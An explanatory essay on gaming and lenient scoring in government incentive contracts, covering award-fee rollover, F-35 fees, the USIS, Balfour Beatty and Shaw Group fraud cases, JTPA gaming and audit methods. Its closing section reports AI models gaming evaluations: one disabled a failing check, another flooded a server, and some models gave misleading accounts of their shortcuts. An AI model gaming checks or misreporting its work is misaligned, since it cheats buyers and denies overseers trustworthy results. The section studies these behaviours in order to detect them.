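Suppose a contract divides a $100m fee pool equally among ten periods, and the contractor scores 80 percent in each of the first five. It has received $40m and missed $10m. Without rollover, it can still earn the $50m assigned to later periods, so the share paid is 40 ÷ (100 − 50), or 80 percent. If officials roll over the missed $10m, it can still earn $60m, and the share becomes 40 ÷ (100 − 60), or 100 percent. If officials roll over all missed fees, the share would also be 100 percent for a contractor that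 scored 50 percent in every period.

The Defense Department objected that it had no obligation to offer the contractor any of the reserve. This criticism is fair, because the figure shows only that the contractor had not yet permanently lost any fee. GAO's finding of lenient scoring does not depend on that figure, since the 93 percent median is based on what officials paid in each period.

Rollover was common elsewhere too. GAO estimated that officials used it on 52 percent of award-fee contracts and gave contractors a second chance at $669m. When officials rolled fee over, they moved an average of 86 percent of the unearned fee to a later period. If the contractor then earned 93 percent of that money, it would recover about 80 cents of each dollar it had lost to a poor score.

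Officials defended rollover as a way to keep leverage, because a contractor that has permanently lost a fee has no financial reason to fix the problem behind the loss. A program can also use the money for something the original plan overlooked. The Joint Strike Fighter program used its reserve to encourage the contractor to track awards to small businesses and communicate better with partner countries. But it also used the reserve to reward cost control, which the regular plan already covered, so the contractor could fail on cost and then get a second chance to earn money for it. The military services' own handbooks said officials should rarely use rollover.

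### Why officials score leniently

Board members and fee-determining officials often assumed that the contractor should receive the whole fee unless they could point to specific failures. GAO cited research that found this, including Thomas Snyder's 2001 study of Air Force contracts.

The fee depends heavily on where the board starts. Suppose a period has ten equally weighted criteria and $1m at stake, and the contractor exceeds the requirements on two criteria, misses one and meets the other seven. A board that starts from the full $1m and deducts for the failure pays $900,000, while one that starts from zero and pays only for outstanding work pays $200,000. Under the current federal scale, this performance would probably count as Good, which is worth between $510,000 and $750,000.

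Starting from full marks also means that officials only have to explain low scores. An official who wants to cut the fee must document a failure and be ready to defend the decision on appeal. Granting nearly all of the fee takes less work, and researchers found that many ratings had little written justification.

Officials also rely on the contractor for data, early warnings and help with changes, and a harsh score can damage that relationship.

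The program office may also share responsibility for the results. GAO observed that competition for funding leads programs to underestimate costs and promise too much. Officials who know the original schedule was unrealistic may think it unfair to punish the contractor for missing it. A poor rating can also give the program's critics in Congress a reason to cut its budget. GAO did not measure how much each motive mattered.

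### What contractors do to protect their scores

In its self-assessment, a contractor can describe each achievement in detail and blame the problems on suppliers or the government. It can also send senior managers to make the case to the board. An official who expects an appeal may decide that a few percentage points aren't worth the argument.

A contractor can use its self-assessment to tell the board about work that the board's monitors missed, and it can appeal to correct a mistake. But it is gaming the process if it leaves a known defect out of its self-assessment, delays bad news until the period has ended, or moves good engineers from fixing the design to answering the evaluators' questions. Many plans encouraged this last tactic by making responsiveness one of the criteria.

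A board that reads an honest self-assessment and still pays 93 percent of the available fee for average work is being lenient, and the contractor has not gamed anything. Penalizing contractors would not fix this, because the fault lies with the officials or the plan. An auditor can't tell leniency from gaming by payout figures alone, and would need to compare the self-assessment with what the contractor knew when writing it and check how often appeals raised the score.

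One award-fee plan in GAO's sample, for an intercontinental ballistic missile program, let officials take back fees from earlier periods if they later discovered overruns or defects. This clawback makes it riskier for contractors to hide problems, but officials must be willing to reopen their own decisions to use it.

### The case for the officials

Despite GAO's criticism, many program managers considered award fees an effective way to tell a contractor what the government expected and to influence its behavior (Gill, 2011, *Why Didn't the DoD Defend their FDO's Listed in GAO Report 06-66?*). FDOs are fee-determining officials.

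There is a good argument for judging the contractor separately from the program. Suppose the Air Force adds a requirement that raises an aircraft's development cost by $1 billion and delays it by a year, and the contractor handles the extra work well. The board can fairly rate the contractor highly, but an auditor who compares the fee with the original budget will see a failing program and a generous payment. GAO itself blamed many overruns on decisions the department controlled, such as starting development with immature technology or unstable requirements.

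This argument can explain a high fee on a particular failing program, but it is less convincing when nearly all the scores were high. If boards were scoring only what the contractors controlled, weaker contractors should have received noticeably smaller fees. Either almost every defense contractor was doing excellent work, or the boards weren't distinguishing well between good and average work. The second seems much more likely, given how many plans paid for average work by design.

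The department also defended paying part of the fee for satisfactory work, arguing that the usual alternative was a fixed fee, which the contractor would have received in full for the same performance. GAO replied that officials could use the base fee to reward satisfactory work. The two approaches would have paid similar amounts. With a 7 percent pool and no base fee, paying half the pool for satisfactory work gives the contractor 3.5 percent of contract value, while the maximum base fee was 3 percent. However, a typical payout of 90 percent of the pool gave the contractor 6.3 percent, which left only 0.7 percentage points to motivate better work.

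### The reforms of 2006 to 2009

In March 2006 the Pentagon told its officials to tie award fees to results and to use rollover only in exceptional cases. A year later it capped payment for satisfactory work at half the pool.

The GAO audit *NASA Procurement* (2007) found that NASA already prohibited rollover and told its officials to emphasize results, but that officials did not always follow this guidance. NASA paid 97 percent of the available fee on a data system for its Earth-observing satellites, although the work finished more than two years late and far over its original cost. This suggests that banning rollover does not make boards score more strictly.

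*Federal Contracting* (2009) examined five agencies, including the Defense Department. GAO estimated that limiting rollover on eight defense programs would save more than $450m in fees by late 2010, though this doesn't show that the contractors performed better. Other agencies had changed less. Under one scoring system at the Department of Energy's Office of Science, contractors could earn up to 84 percent of the fee for work that did not meet expectations.

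In October 2009, a government-wide rule then banned rollover, prohibited any award fee for performance below satisfactory, and set the rating scale that officials still use. But a board that wanted to pay 90 percent of the fee could still do so by rating the contractor Very Good. The rollover ban may have made some officials more reluctant to give low scores, because the contractor would now lose the money permanently.

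The department also began to replace award fees with formulas. The Better Buying Power initiative discouraged award fees on service contracts, and the shift continued through 2015. Under a formula, the board no longer decides the final score. But officials still negotiate the formula and decide which events excuse the contractor, and they can amend the contract when the result is inconvenient.

### On-time fees for late aircraft

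The Joint Strike Fighter became the F-35, which Lockheed Martin now builds under contracts that pay a fee for on-time delivery. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) found that for production lots 12 to 14, Lockheed could earn part of this fee for an aircraft that arrived up to 60 days late, though the fee fell with each day of delay. The original contract for lots 15 to 17 extended the limit to 75 days and did not reduce the fee for the first 15 days.

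The exact formula is confidential. If the fee fell in a straight line, the two contracts would have paid the following shares.

| Days late | Lots 12 to 14 | Lots 15 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 75% | 100% |
| 30 | 50% | 75% |
| 45 | 25% | 50% |
| 60 | 0% | 25% |
| 75 | 0% | 0% |

It can make sense to pay part of the fee for a slightly late aircraft. If the whole fee disappeared on the due date, Lockheed would gain nothing by delivering 10 days late instead of 50. The daily reduction gives it a reason to hurry, but the government could create the same incentive for less money. If the full fee were $600,000 and fell by $10,000 a day, the government could instead pay no fee for on-time delivery and charge Lockheed $10,000 for each day of delay, up to 60 days. The government would then pay $600,000 less per aircraft, though Lockheed would probably ask for a higher price,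 which would reduce the saving.

Delivery delays got much worse while the fees were in place. Through 2022, most aircraft arrived on time or with delays that averaged less than a month, according to Task & Purpose's *Every single F-35 delivered to the US military last year was late* (2025). In 2023, 89 of 98 aircraft were late, and in 2024 all 110 were. The average delay rose from 61 days to 238.

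GAO found that Lockheed still earned a large percentage of the on-time fee for lots 13 and 14, which it delivered between 2021 and 2024. The details are a little less damning than the headline of Defense One's *The jets were late. Lockheed got on-time bonuses anyway* (2025). The "hundreds of millions of dollars" that GAO reported covers all of Lockheed's performance fees, including fees for aircraft with few defects. Under the terms for those lots, Lockheed could earn on-time money only for aircraft that were less than about two months late, so it earned none for an aircraft that arrived 238 days late. There is no sign, however, that the fee prevented the longest delays.

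Lot 15 is the clearer example of leniency. Lockheed was late finishing Technology Refresh 3, a package of new hardware and software for the aircraft, and government contract managers projected it would earn almost none of its on-time fee. The F-35 program office then amended the contract to redirect more than $100m of the unearned fee to software laboratories, and more than $100m to repairs, new hardware and test equipment. GAO described this as a second chance for Lockheed to earn the money.

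This worked much like rollover, but the 2009 ban covers only award fees. The program office had a practical reason for the change, since it was spending the money on problems it believed were causing the delays. But it gave up a saving of more than $200m to help the contractor with a late project. Other contractors could reasonably conclude that an unearned fee is still open to negotiation.

The program office was tougher on payments for the aircraft themselves. From July 2024 it accepted aircraft that could not yet fly in combat, but it withheld about $5m on each one until Lockheed met certain conditions. By May 2025 it had accepted 174, which implies it had withheld as much as $870m. That gave Lockheed a good reason to finish the upgrade, whatever happened to its incentive fee.

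The engine contract failed in a different way. Pratt & Whitney earned fees for passing quality tests and for limiting the time it spent assembling each engine, and paid penalties for late delivery. In 2024 it delivered all 123 engines late, by an average of 155 days, mainly because of production and supplier problems. Late parts alone delayed the start of production by four months. A firm can wait months for parts and still assemble an engine quickly once they arrive. The penalties for lots 14 to 16 came to more than $10m, but Pratt & Whitney still earned between 37 and 78 percent of the available fee, worth tens of millions of dollars.

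### Adjusting the score after the fact

Lockheed can also earn fees for keeping the F-35 fleet ready to fly. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) examined the fees tied to the full mission capable rate, the percentage of time an aircraft can perform all its missions. Before calculating the fee each quarter, Lockheed and the program office adjusted the measured rate for problems outside Lockheed's control, such as maintenance the military had put off. The table gives the figures for the first quarter of fiscal year 2023. The A version belongs mainly to the Air Force, the B to the Marine Corps and the C to the Navy.

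| Aircraft | Rate the service required | Lowest rate that earned a fee | Measured rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-35A | 72% | 52% | 31.4% | 37.3% |
| F-35B | 75% | 24.5% | 16.6% | 31.7% |
| F-35C | 75% | 24.8% | 19.2% | 31.5% |

The F-35B and F-35C qualified for a fee only because of the adjustment, and even then they were ready less than half as often as the services required. Between 2020 and 2023, adjustments raised the rate in all 39 results that GAO examined and produced a higher fee in 19 of them. Lockheed received more than $114m of the about $269m available in readiness and supply fees for those years. Without the adjustments, it would have received roughly $60m.

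GAO thought the adjustments appeared valid under the contract. They followed the principle that officials should judge a contractor only on what it controls. But Lockheed has a strong reason to look for every delay the military caused, while officials gain little by looking for good results that Lockheed did not cause. An adjustment process can therefore raise the score even if each change is justified.

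The adjustments also became much larger under the contract that began in 2021. For the F-35B, they added an average of about 4 percentage points in 2020. From the last quarter of fiscal year 2021 through 2023, they added almost 16, which nearly doubled the measured rate. GAO's figures don't show how much of the increase came from new contract terms and how much from more delays by the military.

The program office's explanations show how much it depended on Lockheed. Officials told GAO that the company had a lot of leverage in negotiations and that the services' requirements were higher than contractors considered possible. For 2024, they dropped the readiness fee and paid only for a measure of spare-parts supply. They set its target at 77 percent, down from 82 percent the year before, when performance was already at 76. Officials said the fee was partly meant to keep Lockheed negotiating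 the next contract. It paid just over $3m on a contract worth about $1.6 billion, but it is unusually clear evidence that officials have used a performance fee to maintain a relationship.

Officials also made mistakes in calculating the fees. For 2021 to 2023, they and Lockheed agreed to replace the formula in the contract because it overstated Lockheed's performance, but they never wrote the change down. The government paid an estimated $3.7m less than the written formula required, though an informal change could just as easily have made it pay more.

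### What has changed since the audits

The Pentagon has agreed with much of the criticism but has changed little. The DoD Inspector General (2025) found that by July 2025 the department had paid Lockheed $1.7 billion under the 2024 support contract without reducing the price, even though the aircraft had missed the services' minimum readiness requirements. The inspector general recommended adding incentives that matched those requirements. The department refused, saying it could not change the contract without lengthy negotiations.

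The current support contract runs from 2025 to 2028 and pays Lockheed according to how often a lack of spare parts keeps aircraft from performing all of their missions. Payment starts when that figure falls to 38 percent, and the most demanding target is 24 percent, while the program's own goal is 15 percent. This measure is fairer than overall readiness because Lockheed has more control over parts. But it leaves out Lockheed's work in planning and managing maintenance, and the two sides can again adjust the results if the government doesn't provide enough money for parts.

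Readiness has continued to fall across the American fleet, where the full mission capable rate dropped from 38 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 25 percent in 2025. Lockheed said it had recently invested more than $2 billion to speed up the supply of spare parts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. In June 2026 GAO recommended that future support contracts use penalties, raise the thresholds or drop the incentive fees. The department accepted the recommendation in its draft comments, and officials were already preparing for the contracts that will begin in 2029.

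The department promised to re-evaluate the production fees on both aircraft and engines by September 2026. It said that if new terms worked in production, it would use them more widely across the F-35 program. GAO still listed its recommendation on these fees as open in August 2026.

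## Checking the contractor's numbers

An official can score a contractor strictly and still pay an unearned fee if the data are wrong. The contractor often supplies the data, because it is the first to know when a repair is finished or a worker is hurt, and the agency would have to pay to collect the same facts itself. The contractor can therefore reach a target either by improving the work or, usually at lower cost, by changing the record of it.

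The Italian utility Acea avoided most of this problem by sending its own inspectors to randomly chosen sites. In three American cases, buyers relied heavily on their contractors' records, and the Department of Justice later accused the contractors or their staff of falsifying them.

### USIS and the missing reviews

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) oversaw background checks on applicants for federal jobs and security clearances. U.S. Investigations Services (USIS) did more of this work than any other contractor. Its contracts required it to review the quality of every investigator's report before sending a case to OPM. The Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint* (2014) alleged that between March 2008 and September 2012 the company submitted at least 665,000 cases as complete without finishing those reviews, about 40 percent of its investigations in that period.

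Many of the investigations of those 665,000 people may have been sound, because a case counted if at least one of its reports had missed its review.

Payment depended on a mark that USIS entered itself. After checking a report, a USIS reviewer marked it "Review Complete" in OPM's computer system. Once every report in a case had the mark, the system released the case and OPM owed USIS most of the case's price, which ranged from $95 to $2,500. OPM also paid a discretionary yearly bonus, similar to an award fee, for timeliness, quality and program management. Releasing cases quickly made USIS look timely.

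According to the complaint, staff at first released unreviewed reports by hand. They then used a program called Blue Zone, which could quickly mark large batches as reviewed. They started with the simplest reports, such as a single record check, and moved on to riskier ones if the company was still short of its revenue goal. "Flushed everything like a dead goldfish," one employee wrote to his supervisors on the last day of April 2010.

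OPM paid USIS bonuses of $11.7m for fiscal years 2008 to 2010. The House Oversight Committee Democratic staff's *Contracting Out Security Clearance Investigations* (2014) reports another $4.3m for 2011, for a total of $16m. The ordinary payments were much larger, since the 665,000 cases were worth about $63m even at the lowest price of $95 each. USIS could have earned most of that by doing the reviews, so by skipping them it gained faster payment and a smaller wage bill. Its senior executives also gained, because at least 75 percent of their bonuses depended on earnings and revenue.

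OPM noticed something wrong in April 2011, when it analyzed a week of USIS data from February. Four employees had released 13,113 reports, about 3,278 each, which would leave 44 seconds per report in a 40-hour week. The system's log showed that many of the reports had never been opened by anyone at USIS. USIS blamed software faults and, according to the complaint, continued the practice for another 17 months.

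The Department of Justice alleged that the company also hid what it was doing. It stopped releasing unreviewed cases while OPM's auditors were on site, and it kept some of the defective cases that OPM returned from being logged as defective. It also held a second contract to do final reviews for OPM, including reviews of some of its own cases. Its staff used what they learned from that work to predict which types of case federal reviewers were likely to check, and avoided skipping reviews on those. In February 2014 OPM announced that only federal employees would do the final reviews.

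Blake Percival, who brought the lawsuit, had been director of fieldwork services at USIS. He said the company fired him in June 2011 for refusing to release unfinished cases. He sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and share what it recovers, and the government later took over the case. USIS and its parent filed for bankruptcy in February 2015. According to the Department of Justice, they settled by giving up at least $30m that they said OPM still owed them. No court ruled on whether USIS was liable, so the account of what it did remains the government's allegation, although the complaint quotes many of the company's emails.

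### Balfour Beatty and the repair clock

Balfour Beatty Communities ran housing for military families at 55 American bases. It received a base fee every month and could earn incentive fees every quarter or half-year for meeting targets, mainly on maintenance and residents' satisfaction. To claim an incentive fee, the company sent the Air Force, Army or Navy its own proof that it had met the targets.

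The company pleaded guilty to major fraud in December 2021. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Global Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations*, employees altered data in the software that tracked repairs and destroyed or falsified residents' comment cards from about 2013 to 2019. A Navy investigator said the company had also delayed entering repair requests into the system.

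A late entry is hard to spot. Suppose a family reports a broken heater at 8 a.m. on Monday and a mechanic fixes it at 2 p.m. on Tuesday. The repair took 30 hours. If a clerk doesn't enter the request until 4 p.m. on Monday, the software shows 22 hours, which would meet a 24-hour target. The heater was broken and the mechanic fixed it at the recorded time, so an auditor who looks only at the software will find nothing wrong. To find the late entry, the auditor has to ask the family or check the phone records.

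The false records cost the services money and left families waiting longer for repairs. The services couldn't step in because their data showed a well-run property. When a buyer uses the same numbers to set the fee and to watch for trouble, false numbers can cause it both to overpay and to miss problems.

The company agreed to pay more than $33.6m in fines and $31.8m in restitution. It also accepted three years of probation and an outside compliance monitor. Two of its managers had already pleaded guilty.

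Former employees helped expose the scheme. Reuters published accounts from five of them in 2019 (Singh, 2021). Members of Congress then questioned a company official at a hearing, and just over a month later federal agents searched the company's office at Tinker Air Force Base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By then, the services had been approving fees based on the company's false data for about six years.

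### Injuries at three nuclear sites

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, hired the Shaw Group to maintain and modify three nuclear sites. Part of the firm's bonus depended on safety, which TVA judged by the injury rate and the number of injuries at each site. The Shaw Group's safety manager, Walter Cardin, decided how to classify each injury.

When injuries put the bonus at risk, Cardin recorded them as minor, as causing no lost time or as unrelated to work, according to the trade magazine ISHN. Prosecutors presented evidence of more than 80 injuries from 2004 to 2006 that he had not recorded properly, including broken bones and torn ligaments. The Department of Justice's *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (2013) reports that the resulting bonuses totaled more than $2.5m. Some workers testified that they had received medical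 treatment late or not at all because of the false records.

The Shaw Group paid back twice the bonuses in a civil settlement of about $6.2m, according to World Nuclear News' *Jail sentence for falsification*. A jury convicted Cardin of eight counts of major fraud in November 2012, and a judge sentenced him to six and a half years in prison.

TVA's inspector general spent six years on the case, reviewing more than 500,000 documents and interviewing hundreds of witnesses. The federal workplace safety agency had cited the company in 2007 and referred the matter to prosecutors. Medical records and the injured workers contradicted Cardin's reports. He claimed not to know that the bonuses depended on how he classified injuries, but investigators found papers in his desk drawers linking the two.

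That is a lot of work to recover a $2.5m bonus, and most disputed fees will never get such an investigation. The fraud also damaged the data permanently. According to the US attorney, workers became more reluctant to report injuries. An unreported injury leaves no record to compare with the contractor's log.

These cases show that false data can help a contractor earn fees for years. We can't tell from them how common falsification is, because investigators only know about the firms they caught.

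### True records, reported at the right time

A contractor that can choose when a result counts can manipulate its numbers without falsifying any records. The clearest evidence comes from job-training centers under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), the largest federal training program from the 1980s until Congress replaced it in the late 1990s.

More than 600 local centers trained poor and unemployed people. States gave a center extra money if it met standards for results such as the share of trainees who had jobs when they officially left the program or 13 weeks later. A successful center could add as much as 20 to 30 percent to its regular budget. Staff couldn't take the money as personal bonuses, so a profit-making contractor would probably have a stronger motive to manipulate its results than these centers.

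A center had some choice over when a trainee officially left. Suppose it needs 60 percent of the people it reports this year to have jobs, and 100 people have finished training, of whom 55 have found work. If it reports all of them, it scores 55 percent and misses the award. If it keeps ten of the unemployed trainees on its books until next year, it scores

55 ÷ 90 = 61 percent

and gets the award. Every record is true. A center that is already well above the standard has the opposite motive. If 75 of its 100 trainees have jobs, it can also report 20 unemployed trainees whom it would otherwise have carried into next year. It still scores 75 ÷ 120, or 62.5 percent, and starts the next year with fewer failures waiting.

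Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, examined whether this kind of reporting was only an accounting trick or also took resources, such as staff time, away from useful work. They found that it harmed the program's true goal of raising what trainees could earn.

That result matters because a buyer can tolerate a harmless accounting trick. A chapter by Courty and Marschke in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), a book about these training programs, explains why. If a trick adds six points to every center's score and does no harm, officials can raise the standard by six points and pay the same awards as before. They can't do this without knowing how many points the trick adds, and a higher standard would punish any center that reports honestly. If the trick also makes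 the training worse, raising the standard won't undo the harm.

In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke also proposed a way to detect manipulation without seeing how anyone does it. They compared how closely a measure tracked the program's true goal before and after officials began paying for results on that measure. If the link weakens after payment begins, people have probably found ways to raise the number that don't serve the goal. The paper's data fitted this pattern. An agency can use the test only if it recorded the measure for a while before attaching a fee and has a separate way of measuring the goal.

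### Choosing people who will do well anyway

A training center can also raise its score by enrolling people who were likely to find jobs without its help. Economists call this cream skimming. The table shows two imaginary centers.

| Center | Trainees with jobs afterward | Would have had jobs without training | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolls easy cases | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| Enrolls hard cases | 45% | 30% | 15 points |

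The state sees only the first column, so it rewards the center that did less good. An official would need to know the figures in the middle column, but no contractor's records contain them.

A large experiment, the National JTPA Study, made it possible to estimate that column. At 16 of the centers, researchers randomly assigned accepted applicants either to get access to the program or to wait 18 months. They surveyed both groups about 18 months after the assignment, and some people again at about 30 months. Because chance alone decided who got access, the difference in earnings between the groups measures what the program achieved.

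Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, a paper with the same title as the later book, used these data to examine how much cream skimming reduced the program's benefits. They first ranked each of the two groups by earnings and compared people at the same rank. Among women, the program made no difference to the bottom 20 percent, who earned nothing with or without it. From there to the 90th percentile, the gain was positive and roughly constant, and it was larger at the top. Among men, the gain was flat from the 10th to the 50th percentile, then dipped and rose again. A center that chose slightly stronger applicants from the broad middle of the range would therefore get a better score without doing much more or less good.

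This comparison assumes that training doesn't change anyone's place in the ranking, which nobody can check. So the researchers also tested whether the program helped some kinds of people more than others. They grouped people by employment status, schooling, welfare receipt and time since their last job, and compared the program's effects on earnings and employment at 18 and 30 months. Of the 16 comparisons for each sex, 4 showed a statistically significant difference for women and 1 did for men. With 16 tests at the 5 percent level, chance alone would produce about one significant difference.

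The significant results were also mixed. Women on welfare tended to gain more than other women but were less likely to do well on the paid measure, so cream skimming would pass over some of the women who stood to gain more. Among men, those who already had a job when they applied gained the most in 18-month earnings, so picking them might increase the program's benefits. Heckman and colleagues concluded that cream skimming had only small effects on efficiency.

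That is reassuring, but the samples were too small to be conclusive. Many of the estimated differences between groups were large but not statistically significant, so the study could have missed a substantial loss. Efficiency was also only one of Congress's two aims. The law told centers to serve people who could benefit and people most in need, so a center that turns away the neediest applicants fails the second aim even if total earnings stay the same.

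The same paper found a more serious fault in the measures themselves. The short-term results that earned awards were only weakly related to the program's long-term effects, and sometimes moved in the opposite direction. For example, training can lead a person to go back to school, which lowers earnings this year but raises them later. A center that reported every result honestly and on time could still have earned awards for work that did little good in the long run.

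### Signs of manipulated data

Auditors can start by looking for results that bunch just above a threshold. Suppose a housing contract pays a fee whenever a base finishes at least 90 percent of its repairs on time. An auditor finds 15 quarterly results between 88 and 92 percent, and 12 of them are at or above 90. If results were equally likely to fall on either side, 12 or more of the 15 would reach 90 less than 2 percent of the time.

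Clustering just above a threshold is good evidence that somebody is paying attention to it, but it doesn't show what they are doing about it. Oettinger's 2002 study, which Heckman and colleagues describe in their book, found that undergraduates' scores clustered slightly above the boundaries between grades, probably because students near a boundary worked harder, which isn't cheating. A housing manager may likewise send out an extra crew when a base is at 89 percent. To find out, the auditor has to check the last few repairs that carried each base over the threshold and ask the residents when they first called.

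A lack of bunching doesn't clear the contractor either, because a firm that can change its records freely has no reason to stop at 90 percent. In January 2011, USIS reported submitting 99 percent of its cases by their due dates.

Reports that cluster at the end of a month or year are another reason to look closer. USIS's releases of unreviewed cases rose at the end of each month, quarter and year, according to the complaint. But honest firms also hurry before a deadline, and some work is seasonal. In a 1998 study, Oyer accounted for seasons by comparing similar companies whose financial years ended at different times, and found that sales varied more around each company's own year-end. An auditor can do the same with a contractor that has several contracts with different payment dates. If the surges follow each contract's payment dates, the season can't be the cause.

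To tell hurried work from work that nobody did, the auditor needs to know how long each item took and how often items later failed. At USIS, the pace of 44 seconds a report showed that nobody had done the work. For a training center, the auditor could compare the delay between the end of training and the official departure date for people with and without jobs. If only the unemployed wait a long time, the center may be delaying their departures to avoid reporting failures. But it may still be helping them look for work, so the auditor should ask what services they received while they waited.

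The absence of an expected surge in output can also be a warning sign. In September 2011, while OPM's auditors were visiting, USIS built up a backlog worth almost $8m. Its chief financial officer wrote that most of the shortfall should "flush" in October. An auditor who compared output during the visit with output before and after it would have had reason to ask why it dropped. Answering the auditors' questions would also have taken staff time, but that should have slowed the work only a little.

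The strongest sign of gaming is a gap between the contractor's data and records the contractor can't change. The auditor can compare a random sample of the contractor's entries with medical records, phone logs or the residents' own accounts. Honest clerks make mistakes in both directions. If each mistake is equally likely to help or hurt the contractor, the chance that ten out of ten would help it is about 1 in 1,000.

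One-sided differences still don't prove fraud, because the two sides may be counting different things. The F-35 readiness adjustments that GAO examined all favored Lockheed, yet they appeared valid. The auditor should settle the definitions before calling a difference an error. Proving that someone lied takes evidence of what they knew, such as the papers in Cardin's desk.

The second source also has to be independent of the contractor. Comment cards come from residents, but Balfour Beatty's employees were able to destroy and falsify them. OPM had a final review to catch bad cases, but USIS did some of those reviews too. The log of opened files was better evidence because OPM could examine it without relying on USIS's account.

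Finally, the auditor should check whether the mix of cases has changed. In this example, a change in the mix raises a training center's score by 7.5 points, even though its training is no better.

| Year | Easy cases | Hard cases | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 of 100 find jobs | 40 of 100 find jobs | 55% |
| Second | 105 of 150 find jobs | 20 of 50 find jobs | 62.5% |

The success rates for the two groups are still 70 and 40 percent. An auditor can separate a change in the mix from a change in these rates by applying the second year's rates to the first year's mix, which gives 55 percent again. JTPA set its standards in a similar way. The federal government gave states a statistical formula for adjusting each center's target to its local economy and the kind of people it served. But a formula can adjust only for what is in the records, and staff who meet an applicant can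 also judge how motivated the person is.

A change in the mix of participants doesn't prove that the contractor chose it. The 2011 book reports Heckman and Smith's finding that cream skimming was an important feature of JTPA, but that eligibility rules, people's own choices and whether they had heard of the program also affected who took part. A local factory closing could change the mix within a month. The auditor needs data on everyone who applied, including those the center turned away, to see whether staff began choosing differently.

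Paying more for hard cases helps only partly. *Curbing Creamskimming*, by Courty, Kim and Marschke, found that when incentives made a group more valuable to serve, case workers enrolled more people from it, and the additional people were weaker performers than those they had chosen before. This reduced cream skimming between groups, but case workers could still pick the easier people within each one.

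Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so an auditor learns more by looking for two at once. In a 2003 study of cheating by teachers, Jacob and Levitt looked for classrooms with both unexpected swings in test scores and suspicious patterns in the pupils' answers. A good teacher can produce a jump in scores, but is much less likely to produce odd strings of identical answers as well. An agency could use the same approach to decide which sites to visit unannounced, starting with any base where repair times sit just above the threshold and residents say they waited longer than the software shows.

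## What changes when the contractor supplies an AI system

In the USIS, Balfour Beatty and Shaw Group cases, investigators traced the false records to people who, the government said, knew what they were doing. An AI vendor can game a contract in the same way, but its system may also raise the score in a way that nobody at the vendor chose or even noticed.

Gaming can therefore happen at two levels. Like any contractor, the vendor decides what to optimize for when it picks the measures to train on, the version to submit and the results to report. The system may then exploit a gap between the measure and the result the buyer wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking when the measure is a reward used in training.

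### Gaming that nobody intended

In December 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published examples from its own records of AI models gaming its tests. In one test, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a software program's built-in check fail. It disabled the check instead, and the automated grader counted the bug as fixed. In another, models had to take down a server by exploiting a particular known flaw. The grader tested only whether the server had stopped responding, so GPT-4o ignored the flaw and overwhelmed the server with random data.

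Successful cheating was rare on most of these tests. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman found it in 0.1 to 4.8 percent of the records, depending on the test and the kind of cheating, and described those figures as lower bounds. Failed attempts were much more common.

The rate of reward hacking varies a lot with the task and the model. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites results from METR, a research group that measures AI abilities. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of runs on its general tasks but in more than 30 percent of runs on research engineering. On another benchmark, the newest Claude models never exploited the test, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so 13.9 percent of the time. Closing loopholes in that benchmark cut the exploits by about 88 percent. A low rate on someone else's test is therefore weak evidence of how a vendor's system will behave under the buyer's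 contract.

It is also uncertain how often this happens in ordinary work. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found a weak but positive signal in the studies of reward hacking it assessed. The main uncertainty was whether models would do the same under natural conditions. CAISI's examples partly address this because they come from skill tests that weren't meant to provoke cheating, but they still come from tests rather than ordinary work.

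The UK government's AI Security Institute has found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when the institute asked models about banned shortcuts they had taken in cyber tests, the models called the behavior wrong less than half the time. A buyer should give a system's account of its own work no more weight than a contractor's self-assessment.

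Specification gaming weakens any penalty that depends on intent. To prove fraud, prosecutors need evidence of what somebody knew, such as the emails at USIS. If an AI system disables a check on its own, there may be no such evidence, even though the buyer has paid for equally worthless work. The vendor can still be liable, because the False Claims Act also covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. Refusing to look at the system's records is therefore risky, and a vendor that finds the problem and keeps billing can no longer claim it didn't know. In the remaining cases, the buyer can recover its money only if the contract makes repayment depend on the result alone.

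The two layers can also combine. Suppose an agency pays a vendor $5 for every inquiry that its software marks as resolved, and the vendor tries 20 versions of its system. Nineteen versions resolve 60 of every 100 inquiries. The other resolves only 50, but it marks another 20 as resolved after sending the callers to a different office. It is credited with 70, so the vendor picks it. The agency now pays $350 per 100 inquiries instead of $300, and ten fewer are actually resolved, though nobody at the vendor meant to cheat. The more versions a vendor tries, the more likely it is to find one like this.

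### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

When an AI system is trained, a reward function scores how good each outcome is. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compared the reward function to a contract. A complete contract would state what the contractor receives for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify every fact that matters. Similarly, designers of reward functions miss some situations, decide others aren't worth the engineering effort, and don't know how to express some goals in a form a system can learn from.

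OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game. The system learned to collect points by circling the same targets and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that such misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them as lawyers plan for gaps in a contract.

Outside norms help a human contractor fill gaps in a contract. Suppose someone hires a mover at a fixed price per box, and a vase later appears in the mover's path. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the mover walks around it. If the mover broke it, a court might award damages, other customers might hear about it, and most people would feel bad. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. A robot whose reward depends only on moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that AI systems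 would need some way to draw on the same outside norms.

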